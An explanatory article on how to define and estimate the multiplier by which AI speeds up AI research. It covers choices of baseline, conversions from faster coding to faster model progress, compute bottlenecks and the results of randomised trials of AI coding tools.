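# Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research against a human-only baseline

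## What does a speedup multiplier compare, and why can no one observe it?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own models to do AI research. The models write code, run experiments and analyse results, sometimes working alone for hours. People usually express the benefit as a speedup multiplier, which is how many times faster work or progress goes with AI than it would have gone under a stated baseline. If a laboratory has a multiplier of 2, its researchers do in one year what would have taken them two years under the baseline.

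AI developers want to know the speedup multiplier because it helps them judge whether their safety measures can keep up. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has written a speedup threshold into its safety policy. Governments want to know it because years of progress within months could disrupt national security, and they may come to treat automated AI research as a trigger for state action.

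The multiplier is a ratio:

speedup multiplier = observed pace with AI ÷ pace under the baseline

The numerator, the pace of progress with AI, is hard to measure because AI progress has no natural unit, but that progress did happen and left behind code, test scores and finished models. The denominator, the baseline pace, is usually a counterfactual, which is what would have happened under different conditions. Better record-keeping cannot supply it, because a lab goes through 2026 only once, with AI, and has no records of a 2026 without it.

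The leading developers all use AI, so none of them can serve as a human-only baseline. A lab that didn't use AI would probably also differ from them in money, staff and ambition. A popular alternative is to compare a lab with itself a few years earlier, but it then had fewer people, fewer chips and different problems to solve.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario of how AI might come to automate AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) define the multiplier as the number of weeks of work without AI that would yield as much algorithmic progress as one week with it. Algorithmic progress is improvement in what a model can do for a given amount of computing power. If one week with AI yields as much progress as five weeks without it would, the multiplier is 5.

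### Choosing a baseline

The most natural choice is a human-only baseline, the pace research would have had if people had worked without AI assistance. AI researchers still need models to study, so Kokotajlo and Lifland allow models a "static role" in the no-AI condition. Researchers may run experiments on models and generate training data with them, but may not use them to think up, rank or carry out experiments.

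A baseline with the AI of 2022–23 gives researchers the early chatbots and code-completion tools but nothing later. People who remember working that way can picture it fairly easily. The multiplier is a little lower than against a baseline with no AI, because the early tools already provide some of the speedup.

A third possible baseline is last year's tools. The forum essay *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes timing people on the same tasks with one generation of model and then with the next. This is practical because few engineers refuse to work with a slightly older model, though many now refuse to work without one. However, the result measures only the speedup from one generation to the next. Three successive speedups of 1.3 would multiply to about 2.2 only if the tasks stayed comparable, and they tend not to. The essay also warns that a test built from the kind of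 task engineers do today will show a larger gain than they get in practice, because developers train each new model on such tasks.

The last option is to use a fixed historical pace as the baseline. Both sides of the ratio are then observable, which is a big advantage, but the ratio compares two periods, not research with and without AI. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, used this kind of baseline in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study it ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked forecasters whether any two-year period before 2029 would match the growth in "effective compute" of the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would be a threefold acceleration. Effective compute measures the gap between two models by how much more computing power the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. Even with the definition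 spelled out, METR saw signs that some participants had interpreted it differently.

Anthropic's threshold also rests on a historical pace. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study conducted from inside the company, used a later period. METR found that the company's models were likely improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani (2026), *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, shortened that to twice as fast as a year ago.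 Neither version of METR's finding uses a human-only baseline, because researchers were already using AI tools in 2024 and 2025. A comparison with no AI at all would give a higher figure if those tools were already helping noticeably, and a lower one if extra computing power accounts for part of the doubling.

Specialists mix up baselines too. In late 2024 and early 2025, the AI 2027 team asked a few researchers at leading AI companies how much AI was multiplying algorithmic progress, and four of them put it at about 1.1 to 1.2. The AI 2027 website gave 1.13 for April 2025. A reader who thought the multiplier was closer to 2 challenged the team online. During the argument, one of the forecasters realised that the survey's baseline was a world without post-2022 AI, while the website's was a world without post-2023 AI. The reader had taken the website's baseline to be no AI at all, and expected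 most people to read it the same way.

The reader asked why the baseline wasn't a world without AI. The forecaster replied that such a world was further back and harder to imagine, and that a recent baseline was more convenient for modelling the future. The forecaster also doubted that many readers were misled in a way that mattered. Yet there is a similar mismatch in Kokotajlo and Lifland's paper, where a table heading gives the baseline as "humans-only" but the definition below it excludes only "post-2024 AIs". The tools of 2022 and 2023 were weak, so the two baselines probably give similar multipliers. But when the multiplier is 1.13, even a difference of a few hundredths is a substantial part of the claimed effect.

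### One lab, three multipliers

An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a lab made 10 units of progress in 2023 and 18 last year, and now makes 24 a year with AI. Suppose also that, with its current staff and computing power, it would now make 12 a year without AI.

| Baseline | Pace (units a year) | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| The lab today, without AI | 12 | 24 ÷ 12 = 2.0 |
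| The lab's pace in 2023 | 10 | 24 ÷ 10 = 2.4 |
| The lab's pace last year | 18 | 24 ÷ 18 = 1.33 |

All three figures are arithmetically correct. A lab that wanted to impress investors could quote 2.4, and one that wanted to stay below a threshold of 2 could quote 1.33. Only the 2.0 isolates the effect of AI, but calculating it requires the pace of 12, which is the only pace in the table that nobody could have observed.

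A historical baseline can overstate or understate the effect of AI. The 2.4 overstates it because it multiplies the effect of AI, 2.0, by 1.2, the rise from 10 to 12 that the lab would have managed anyway. If the no-AI pace had instead fallen to 8 because the remaining problems were harder, the multiplier for AI would be 3.0, but the comparison with 2023 would still give 2.4.

Last year's pace also differs slightly from what today's lab would achieve with last year's tools, because the lab has grown. With those tools, it might make 20 units instead of last year's 18, so the newest tools would multiply output by 1.2.

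### Why the baseline moves

The human-only pace would have changed over the years even if nobody had used AI. Labs hire staff and buy chips, but they also use up their easier ideas, so each improvement takes more work than the last. Cotra argues that before AI contributed much, growth in staff and computing power roughly offset this growing difficulty, and progress held a steady rate. If so, the old pace is a reasonable guide to the human-only pace only while staff and computing power keep growing as before.

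The trend from before AI may not continue, because AI itself changes how much a lab invests. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their ideas. A before-and-after comparison then mixes the effect of AI's help with the effect of the extra computing power. If the lab bought that computing power only because AI made it worth buying, it is also unclear whether the imaginary lab without AI should have it.

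The multiplier also depends on staffing. If a company dismisses researchers whose work AI has taken over, it would progress much more slowly without AI, because fewer people are left to do the work by hand. Its multiplier therefore rises sharply even though the AI has not changed. Kokotajlo and Lifland avoid this by fixing the baseline to the projected workforce a leading company would have had if past hiring trends had continued without automation. They call this the "least bad solution" they have found, though the multiplier then no longer reflects the people a company actually employs.

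Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner. A lab that switched off its AI today would face the hard problems it has now reached, while a lab that had never had AI would still be working on easier ones. "Without AI" could describe either lab. Kokotajlo and Lifland exclude these diminishing returns from their multiplier to isolate the effect of AI.

Skills and working habits shift as well. Programmers who have delegated most of their coding for a year get out of practice, and their teams may have reorganised around AI agents. If they lost access to the AI, they would at first work more slowly than people who had never had it, so a test that removed the AI would partly measure the disruption of losing it.

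People also choose different work once AI is available. METR (2026) illustrates this with a software engineer who works eight hours a day. Without AI, a document and a pull request (a packaged change to a program's code) each take an hour, and the engineer does four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. The old set of tasks would take eight hours without AI and six with it, a gain of 33%. The new set would take twelve hours without AI and eight with it, a gain of 50%.

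METR shows that the gain in the value of the work lies between these two figures if the engineer divides the time sensibly. The figure for the old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made faster, while the figure for the new tasks includes work that would not have been worth doing by hand. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, a simple formula for two kinds of work that complement each other, the gain is about 41%. The range widens as AI improves. When the time for a pull request falls from five hours to one, METR calculates a gain of 67% on the old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on the new tasks.

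### Estimating the missing pace

Researchers cannot observe the counterfactual, so they estimate it in four main ways: running randomised experiments, asking people, inferring it from output, or inferring it from trends.

In a randomised trial, chance decides whether a task or person gets AI. Suppose programmers list 400 tasks and toss a coin for each one to decide whether they may use AI. Hard and easy tasks will be split about equally between the two groups, so the average time without AI shows roughly how long the AI-assisted tasks would have taken on average without it. The trial can't show this counterfactual for any single task. It is also hard to scale up to a whole company, because a single lab cannot be its own control group and there are too few leading labs to assign at random.

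Random assignment balances only the people and tasks that enter a trial. If these differ systematically from the people and tasks left out, the result can be biased, which is called a selection effect. METR (2026) ran into this bias in a trial of AI coding tools, when more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those developers are plausibly the ones AI helps most, so METR thinks the measured speedup was probably too low.

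Surveying researchers is much easier. They can estimate how long last month's work would have taken without AI, and they know that work better than any outsider. But they cannot check their estimates, because they did the work only once. In an early-2025 trial, METR (2025) found that experienced developers took 19% longer on their tasks when they were allowed to use AI, even though they believed it made them faster.

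Analysts can estimate the speedup from output by counting what researchers produce, such as code, before and after they adopt AI. METR (2026), for example, defines uplift, the gain in output from having AI, as output after AI divided by output before it. This assumes that without AI, researchers would have kept producing as much as they did in the earlier period, so the ratio also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two periods.

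Inferring from trends means extending the earlier rate of model improvement and measuring how far the present departs from it. METR's estimate for Anthropic uses this method, and Bot Mutiny reports a central figure of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A confidence interval is a range that allows for chance variation in limited data. If researchers could repeat a study many times and compute a 95% interval each time, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true value. The interval does not account for uncertainty about the method itself. When METR varied its choices of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR's overall judgement allowed for anything from about 1.3 to 3. The interval also does not show what caused the acceleration, and it would be just as wide if all of the acceleration had come from extra chips.

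## How does a faster task become faster research?

If AI lets researchers write code ten times faster, their lab's models will improve less than ten times faster, because researchers do more than write code, their experiments still need computing power, and some of the improvement in models comes from bigger training runs. People use "productivity uplift" for the gain at any stage from writing code to improving models, so they can honestly give very different multipliers for the same AI at the same lab.

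### What "productivity uplift" can mean

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a staff poll that put the productivity uplift from a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, at about 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that outsiders couldn't tell what had become four times greater, and he listed several things the figure could mean.

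The speed gain on current work is how many times as long a company would have needed to do last week's work without AI. It differs from the value gain, which is how much more worthwhile work the company gets done with AI.

Serial labour acceleration is the factor by which staff without AI would have to work faster to be as productive as they are with it. Greenblatt imagines employees who have no AI but do four hours of work every hour without tiring, whether they are coding, thinking or in meetings. If the company would be equally happy with these employees or with its present staff using AI, its serial labour acceleration is 4.

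Parallel labour acceleration is how many times larger a staff without AI would have to be to match the productivity of the present staff with AI. Four times as many people achieve much less than the same people working four times faster, because people working in parallel duplicate effort and have to coordinate. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, call this "stepping on toes". On one harsh assumption, 50 times as many workers achieve only as much as the original staff working five times faster.

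People also quote the share of work done by AI, which Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes as one of three measurements for informing the public. If AI does 90% of the work, each person does not necessarily achieve ten times as much. AI may have taken over the easy parts, or may be doing work nobody would otherwise have bothered with, and people need time to work out what to ask for. Greenblatt considers AI doing 90% of the work far less useful than a tenfold serial labour acceleration, and sees no good way to convert one into the other.

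All of these measures concern the work that goes into research. Two others measure its results. Algorithmic progress leaves out gains from extra computing power, and overall AI progress is improvement in model capabilities from all sources.

### Amdahl's law

Each researcher at a hypothetical lab spends 40 hours on a typical project: 20 on coding and 20 on reading, planning, meetings and interpreting results. AI makes the coding ten times as fast and doesn't help with the rest. The project now takes 2 + 20 = 22 hours, which is 40 ÷ 22, or about 1.82, times as fast.

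Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the general formula. If a share *s* of the time goes on tasks that become *b* times faster, then

speedup of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *b*)

Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still need the other 20 hours, so faster coding alone can't produce a speedup greater than 2. Making coding 100 times faster instead of ten raises the speedup only from 1.82 to 1.98. Once coding is fast, a modest speedup in the other work helps more than speeding up coding further. If AI made coding ten times faster and the other work just 1.3 times faster, the overall speedup would be 2.3.

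The law applies when researchers keep doing the same mix of work. In this lab, they would start the next project as soon as they finished the last and spend only 9% of their time coding.

### When people change what they do

When code takes less time to write, researchers usually use more of it. They might run an extra experiment, or write a quick program to settle a question they would once have argued about. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) shows how the resulting speedup in research depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another.

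If coding and other research work are perfect complements, like left and right shoes, extra code is useless without more of everything else. Amdahl's law describes this case. If they are perfect substitutes, researchers drop everything else and spend all their time coding. A common assumption between these extremes is the Cobb–Douglas formula, which has an elasticity of substitution of 1 and implies that researchers keep dividing their time as before. When coding is half the job, the value of the work is the square root of the product of code and other work, so ten times as much code multiplies value by √10, or about 3.16.

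Cunningham's general formula, for an elasticity *e*, is

value gain = ((1 − *s*) + *s* × *b*^(*e* − 1))^(1 ÷ (*e* − 1))

For the imaginary lab, it gives these results:

| Elasticity of substitution | Value gain | Share of time spent coding with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (perfect complements, Amdahl's law) | 1.82 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.31 | 24% |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.16 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 91% |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 10 | 100% |

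The tool is equally fast in every row, yet the value gain ranges from under 2 to 10. The last column helps identify which row applies, because Cunningham notes that one can calculate the elasticity from how people divided their time before and after AI. This calculation assumes that people divide their time sensibly and that the elasticity stays the same throughout. Cunningham considers the second assumption risky when the speedup is large.

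In the Cobb–Douglas row, researchers still code for 20 hours a week, but now produce what used to take 200 hours. Without AI, this week's work would take them 200 + 20 = 220 hours instead of 40, so AI speeds up their current work by a factor of 5.5. As in METR's example of documents and pull requests, the value gain is smaller, at 3.16. The serial labour acceleration is also 3.16, since staff who did everything 3.16 times faster would produce 3.16 times as much of both kinds of work.

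The speed gain can exceed the value gain by any amount. METR uses the name "Cadillac task" for something people do only because AI has made it quick. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) gives an example from one author's own experience. The author began building apps for private use once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Work that would have taken months now took minutes. But earlier tools had also made apps quicker to build, and the author hadn't bothered to build them then, so the apps can't have been worth much.

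Cunningham compares this to a machine that turns lead into gold and cuts the price of gold by 99%. If a person then spends 1% of their income on gold, buying the same things at the old prices would have taken almost twice their income. But the machine hasn't made them twice as rich, because they were content to own almost no gold at the old price.

Time savings calculated from records of AI use cover only the tasks people chose to do with AI. METR (2026) analyzed 5,305 transcripts of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, from seven of its technical staff. A language model estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared that with the time people spent. By this measure, the tasks were done roughly 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI. The gain in what the staff achieved overall was probably much smaller, because they had chosen which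 tasks to do with AI.

### From faster researchers to faster progress

Faster researchers still need experiment compute, which is the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to do the final training of a model. Tadepalli points out that researchers need this compute to learn which of their ideas work, and that the computers have nothing useful to run without researchers.

Greenblatt's conversion starts from a simple case. If staff worked four times faster and also had four times the experiment compute, algorithmic progress would be four times faster. To handle cases where the two grow by different amounts, Greenblatt uses another Cobb–Douglas formula, this time combining labour with computing power:

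algorithmic progress = labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

Labour here means serial labour acceleration, and all three quantities are multiples of their values without AI. The exponents are Greenblatt's estimates of how much each input matters. They add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by four multiplies progress by four.

Now suppose AI makes labour four times faster and experiment compute stays the same. Algorithmic progress becomes 4^0.55 = 2.14 times faster.

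Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of overall AI progress to better algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Faster researchers speed up only the algorithmic part, so overall progress is 2/3 × 2.14 + 1/3 = 1.76 times as fast, which Greenblatt gives as 1.75.

By the same calculation, doubling overall progress would require algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times faster, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. Labour would then have to be 2.5^(1 ÷ 0.55) = 5.3 times faster.

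Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers 0.7 and 0.3 "somewhat plausible", either way round. The choice matters a great deal:

| Exponents (labour, compute) | Algorithmic progress with 4x labour | Overall progress with 4x labour | Labour needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 2.64 | 2.09 | 3.7x |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 2.14 | 1.76 | 5.3x |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 1.52 | 1.34 | 21x |

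Speeding up labour fourfold more than doubles overall progress in the first row but adds only a third in the last. Nobody has measured the exponents well enough to rule out either result.

Anthropic's view is more conservative than any row in the table. It estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it was observing, which would be about 40x if the 4x in its poll meant serial labour acceleration. Redwood Research's Greenblatt was very sceptical of this estimate. Under the table's middle row, a 40x acceleration would make overall progress more than five times faster, while Anthropic's figure would require a labour exponent of about 0.25. The poll's 4x may not have meant serial labour acceleration, in which case the two estimates don't conflict.

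The share of progress that comes from algorithms is uncertain too. Greenblatt puts it at two thirds, while Davidson and Houlden put it at half. With Greenblatt's main exponents, using half instead of two thirds raises the labour needed for a doubling from 5.3x to 7.4x. Davidson's *Speed-up calculator* also uses half, so 3.3 times faster software progress makes overall progress about 2.1 times faster. With two thirds, overall progress would be 2.5 times faster.

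Estimates from the same formula can seem to disagree when they measure different things. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa used Greenblatt's exponents and found that doubling the pace of research and development (R&D) requires 3.5x labour. Greenblatt's own figure, 5.3x, is for doubling overall progress, including the third that comes from larger training runs.

The table below uses the imaginary lab to show how much these measures can differ. It assumes Cobb–Douglas at both stages, Greenblatt's main exponents and unchanged experiment compute. It also assumes that quadrupling the staff is worth as much as doubling the speed at which they work.

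| What is measured | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Speed of coding | 10 |
| Parallel labour acceleration | 10 |
| Speed gain on current work | 5.5 |
| Value gain, and serial labour acceleration | 3.2 |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.9 |
| Speed gain on the old mix of work | 1.8 |
| Overall AI progress | 1.6 |

AI might also write 95% of this lab's code. A journalist could quote any of these figures correctly and call it the lab's "AI speedup".

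### From faster progress back to researchers

Cotra worked backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, asking how much AI must have sped up the researchers if it caused the doubling.

Larger training runs account for part of progress, so algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than a factor of two. Cotra suggests 2.5 to 3, which is what the formula gives if algorithms account for two thirds to half of progress. Cotra then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain. Cotra also assumes that labour and experiment compute matter about equally, which makes the labour exponent 0.5. Labour must then have sped up by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or roughly 4 to 9 times.

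Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration was 1.5 to 2.8. If AI caused all of that acceleration and algorithms make up two thirds of progress, the implied labour acceleration is between about 3 and 14. That range doesn't include uncertainty about the exponents.

Cotra's 4 to 9 is the labour acceleration needed to double the pace at first. Keeping it doubled takes more, because faster progress brings diminishing returns sooner. Suppose a lab used to double the efficiency of its algorithms once a year, and each doubling made the next one take 40% more research effort, which growth in staff and computing power covered. AI then makes algorithmic progress 2.5 times faster, which takes 2.5² = 6.25 times the labour. After six months the lab has made 1.25 doublings, but its staff and computing power have grown only enough to cover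 half a doubling. Because of the extra 0.75 of a doubling, it needs 1.4^0.75 = 1.29 times the effort it would otherwise have needed by then. If labour has to supply all of that increase, it must rise by a further factor of 1.29², or 1.66. Maintaining the same 2.5-fold pace now takes a labour acceleration of just over 10, up from 6.25 six months earlier.

The numbers in this example are invented, but Cotra's estimate for Anthropic is also about 10. Cotra calls that estimate very uncertain. Greenblatt's estimate of 5.3 is lower mainly because it leaves out diminishing returns. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of around 12x. This supports Cotra's estimate only weakly, because other plausible exponents would have put it far from 12.

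The figure of 10 refers to a serial speedup. Cotra compares it to putting every researcher in a "time warp bubble" where ten days pass for each day outside, and doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring more people, however many it hired.

Diminishing returns also affect whether faster research can keep accelerating itself. Davidson and Houlden model a future in which AI does all the research, so better software provides more research labour. If this extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, progress keeps speeding up even with no new chips. Otherwise it slows down after the initial jump. They estimate about a 60% chance that progress will speed up, at least at first.

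### Does computing power hold research back?

The conversions above all assume that more labour can make up for limited experiment compute. Some people doubt this, because if researchers already have more ideas than they have the compute to test, working faster will only add to the backlog of untested ideas.

The disagreement is again about an elasticity of substitution, this time between research labour and experiment compute, as in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Greenblatt's formula has an elasticity of 1. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the same weights of 0.55 and 0.45, four times the labour makes algorithmic progress 1.7 times faster instead of 2.14. This fairly small difference grows quickly as labour increases. A hundred times the labour gives 2.2 instead of 12.6, and the figure cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.45 = 2.22 however much labour is added. Doubling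 overall progress requires algorithmic progress to be 2.5 times faster, so it would be impossible without more computing power. If AI labour alone doubled a lab's overall progress, the bottleneck would have to be less severe than an elasticity of 0.5 implies.

Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that if AI were much more advanced, the time experiments take to run would limit progress. One said there was already a backlog of experiments, so much more labour would not speed things up enormously. Davidson and Houlden also allow for this bottleneck when they estimate the effect of replacing every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times faster than a human. Their median estimate is that software progress would become only eight times faster, with a range of 2 to 32.

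Those who doubt that computing power is a bottleneck point out that the amount available for AI research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025, and researchers found good uses for it throughout. They argue that if labour and computing power only worked well in a narrow range of proportions, research should have stalled along the way. Extra researchers would also surely have been useful a few years ago, when labs had a hundredth of the computing power. Chips have multiplied much faster than staff since then, so labour should now be the scarcer input.

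Greenblatt has also addressed the question with a thought experiment about two companies. NormalCorp is a future AI company with 4,000 researchers, 10 million advanced chips and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 researchers of middling ability and only one week, but it has 500 million chips, so both companies can do the same total computation. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match SlowCorp's progress. If so, cutting labour greatly reduces progress even when total computation stays the same.

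A third company, AutomatedCorp, has 200,000 researchers as good as the best in the world and the equivalent of 50 years to work, again with the same total computation. Greenblatt argues that if SlowCorp would make progress ten times slower than a normal company, AutomatedCorp should be faster by at least about the same factor, and guesses 20. Anyone who expects a large slowdown from less labour but almost no speedup from more has to explain why extra labour would stop mattering at just the level companies have today.

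One critic replied that the comparison is unfair to SlowCorp, which has 625,000 chips per researcher but uses methods suited to today's mix of people and chips. A normal large training run takes longer than SlowCorp's week. A company that had always had so many chips and so little time would have learned to finish training runs in a day by spreading them over far more chips, and would have automated much of the routine tuning that people now do. The critic thought this better-adapted SlowCorp was the right comparison. It would still be slower than a normal company, but the critic had no idea by how much.

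This is a good objection to the factor of ten, though it doesn't show that extra labour is useless. The objection also applies to AutomatedCorp. A lab that suddenly gained a huge AI workforce would still be using methods designed for scarce labour, so its progress might speed up only modestly until it had reorganised. Another critic thought 10x was more likely than 20x for AutomatedCorp, because many research groups working in parallel would keep making the same discoveries.

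Evidence from inside a lab would be more useful than reasoning about imaginary companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't easily check this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

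## What did randomised trials of AI coding tools find?

Randomised trials give the most direct evidence of how much AI speeds up the coding part of a researcher's job. In most of the trials that companies and academics ran between 2022 and 2024, AI made programmers faster. In METR's early-2025 trial, AI slowed down experienced developers working on code they knew well.

### The earlier trials

Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, tested GitHub Copilot, an early AI coding tool that suggests code as a programmer types. In May and June 2022, they asked 95 freelance programmers to write a simple web server in JavaScript as quickly as possible, and randomly chose who got Copilot. Those with it took 71 minutes on average, and those without it took 161. The paper calls this "55.8% faster", but 55.8% is the reduction in time, and the speed multiplier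 is 161 ÷ 71, or about 2.3. The estimate is rough because the sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved runs from 21% to 89%, which means a multiplier between about 1.3 and 9.

This was an easy test for Copilot. The server was a small, self-contained program of a kind that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. Participants earned between $160 for finishing within half an hour and $20 for taking more than two and a half hours, and their code only had to pass 12 automatic checks. The averages also leave out 25 people who did not complete both the task and the follow-up survey. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, or its owner, Microsoft.

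Other trials studied programmers in their normal jobs. In 2022 and 2023, Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before the rest. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests they completed each week by 26%. The standard error is 10.3 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the manufacturer, and only Microsoft's was clearly above zero.

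These experiments were imprecise despite their size, partly because many developers ignored the offer. Only 8.5% of those offered Copilot at Microsoft signed up in the first two weeks, and reminders five months later raised the share to 42.5%. Cui and colleagues adjusted for this. In a simplified case, if offering a tool raises a group's output by 10%, and 40% of the group start using it because of the offer, the gain per user is 10 ÷ 0.4, or 25%. The division also magnifies random error. Microsoft lost its comparison group early, when developers without Copilot heard about it and asked for access. Accenture abandoned a second experiment after layoffs affected 42% of the participants. That experiment's very noisy estimate was a 39% fall in pull requests, and including it would lower the combined gain to 21%.

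Pull requests are also an imperfect measure because developers can submit more of them by splitting their work into smaller pieces, though Cui and colleagues think their typical size probably stays stable within a company. Their evidence on quality is mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a slightly larger share of the code after developers adopted Copilot, but at Accenture a smaller share of attempts to compile the code succeeded.

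*How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of Google's own AI tools on 96 of its engineers in the summer of 2024. The engineers had a more realistic task than the web server task. They had to add a message-logging service to ten files of unfamiliar code, using Google's internal systems. Those with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 for those without. After adjusting for seniority, daily coding hours and experience with AI tools, Paradis and colleagues estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a 40% cut to a 3% increase.

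In a trial at ANZ Bank, about 100 people did algorithmic programming tasks in Python over six weeks, according to *Echoes of AI* (2025). *Dear Diary* (2024) reports that Copilot also raised their productivity by an average of 42%.

### METR's early-2025 trial

Tasks set by researchers are artificial, and counts of finished work can rise without more work getting done. METR's trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), avoided both problems. The developers did real work, and they wrote down each task before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so splitting one task into two afterwards would not have made AI look better.

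The 16 developers all contributed regularly to large open-source projects, meaning software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour rather than by the task, because paying by the task might have encouraged them to rush or to split their work into small pieces.

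Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other jobs the project needed, breaking up any that would take more than two hours. For every task, they forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use generative AI on it. When it was allowed, they could choose any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI that can search and change files, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They submitted the finished work for the project's usual review, made any changes the reviewer wanted, and reported the total time taken.

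The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours each on average. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The multiplier is 1 ÷ 1.19, or 0.84, with an interval of 0.72 to 0.98. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they believed it had cut it by 20%.

| Trial | Participants | Work | Multiplier |
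|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, 2022 | One set task | 2.3 |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers, 2022–23 | Their normal jobs | 1.26 (pull requests) |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, 2024 | One set task | 1.27 |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers, 2025 | Real tasks they had listed | 0.84 |

### How METR calculated the 19%

The simplest method, dividing the average time with AI by the average time without it, gives a slowdown of 34%. But the coin tosses happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, which distorts the comparison. Developers had forecast that those tasks would take 116 minutes on average without AI, compared with 106 for the others. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

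Becker and colleagues corrected for it with a regression, a formula fitted to all 246 tasks:

log(time taken) = *a* + *b* × AI + *d* × log(forecast time without AI) + error

"AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. The number *b* is how much being allowed to use AI changes the logarithm of the time, for tasks with the same forecast. A difference between logarithms corresponds to a ratio, so a task that grows from 10 minutes to 12 counts the same as one that grows from 100 to 120. The ratio of the time with AI allowed to the time without it is e^*b*. METR's *b* was about 0.17, and e^0.17 is 1.19, so tasks took about 19% longer when developers could use AI.

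The developers' forecasts make the estimate more precise because they explain much of the variation in how long tasks took. They cannot bias it, because the developers made them before each task was randomly assigned.

Other versions of the regression produced similar estimates. Becker and colleagues also checked developers' reported times against the length of their screen recordings. For tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% using reported times and 25% using the recordings. About 12% of tasks had not gone through review when the study ended, so their final times were partly estimates. The slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even when the researchers assumed that every unreviewed task in one group would need another hour and those in the other group would need none.

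### The gap between belief and measurement

The developers were good at judging which tasks would take longest. The correlation between their forecasts and the actual times was about 0.6, where 1 would be perfect. They also had some idea of where AI would help most, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they had forecast the largest savings. But they misjudged the average effect, and outside experts were further off. METR described the study to 34 economists, who predicted an average time saving of 39%, and 54 machine-learning specialists, who predicted 38%.

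People can also underestimate how much AI speeds them up. In the Copilot experiment, Peng and colleagues asked participants who had used the tool how much it had raised their productivity. Their average answer was 35%, although they had worked more than twice as fast as those without it. Participants without Copilot watched a one-minute video about it and guessed how much it would have helped them, and they also averaged 35%. Participants seem to have learned little about how much time Copilot saved from using it for an hour. METR's developers had much longer to learn, but their estimate only moved from 24% to 20%. Surveys that ask staff how much faster AI makes them could easily contain errors of this size.

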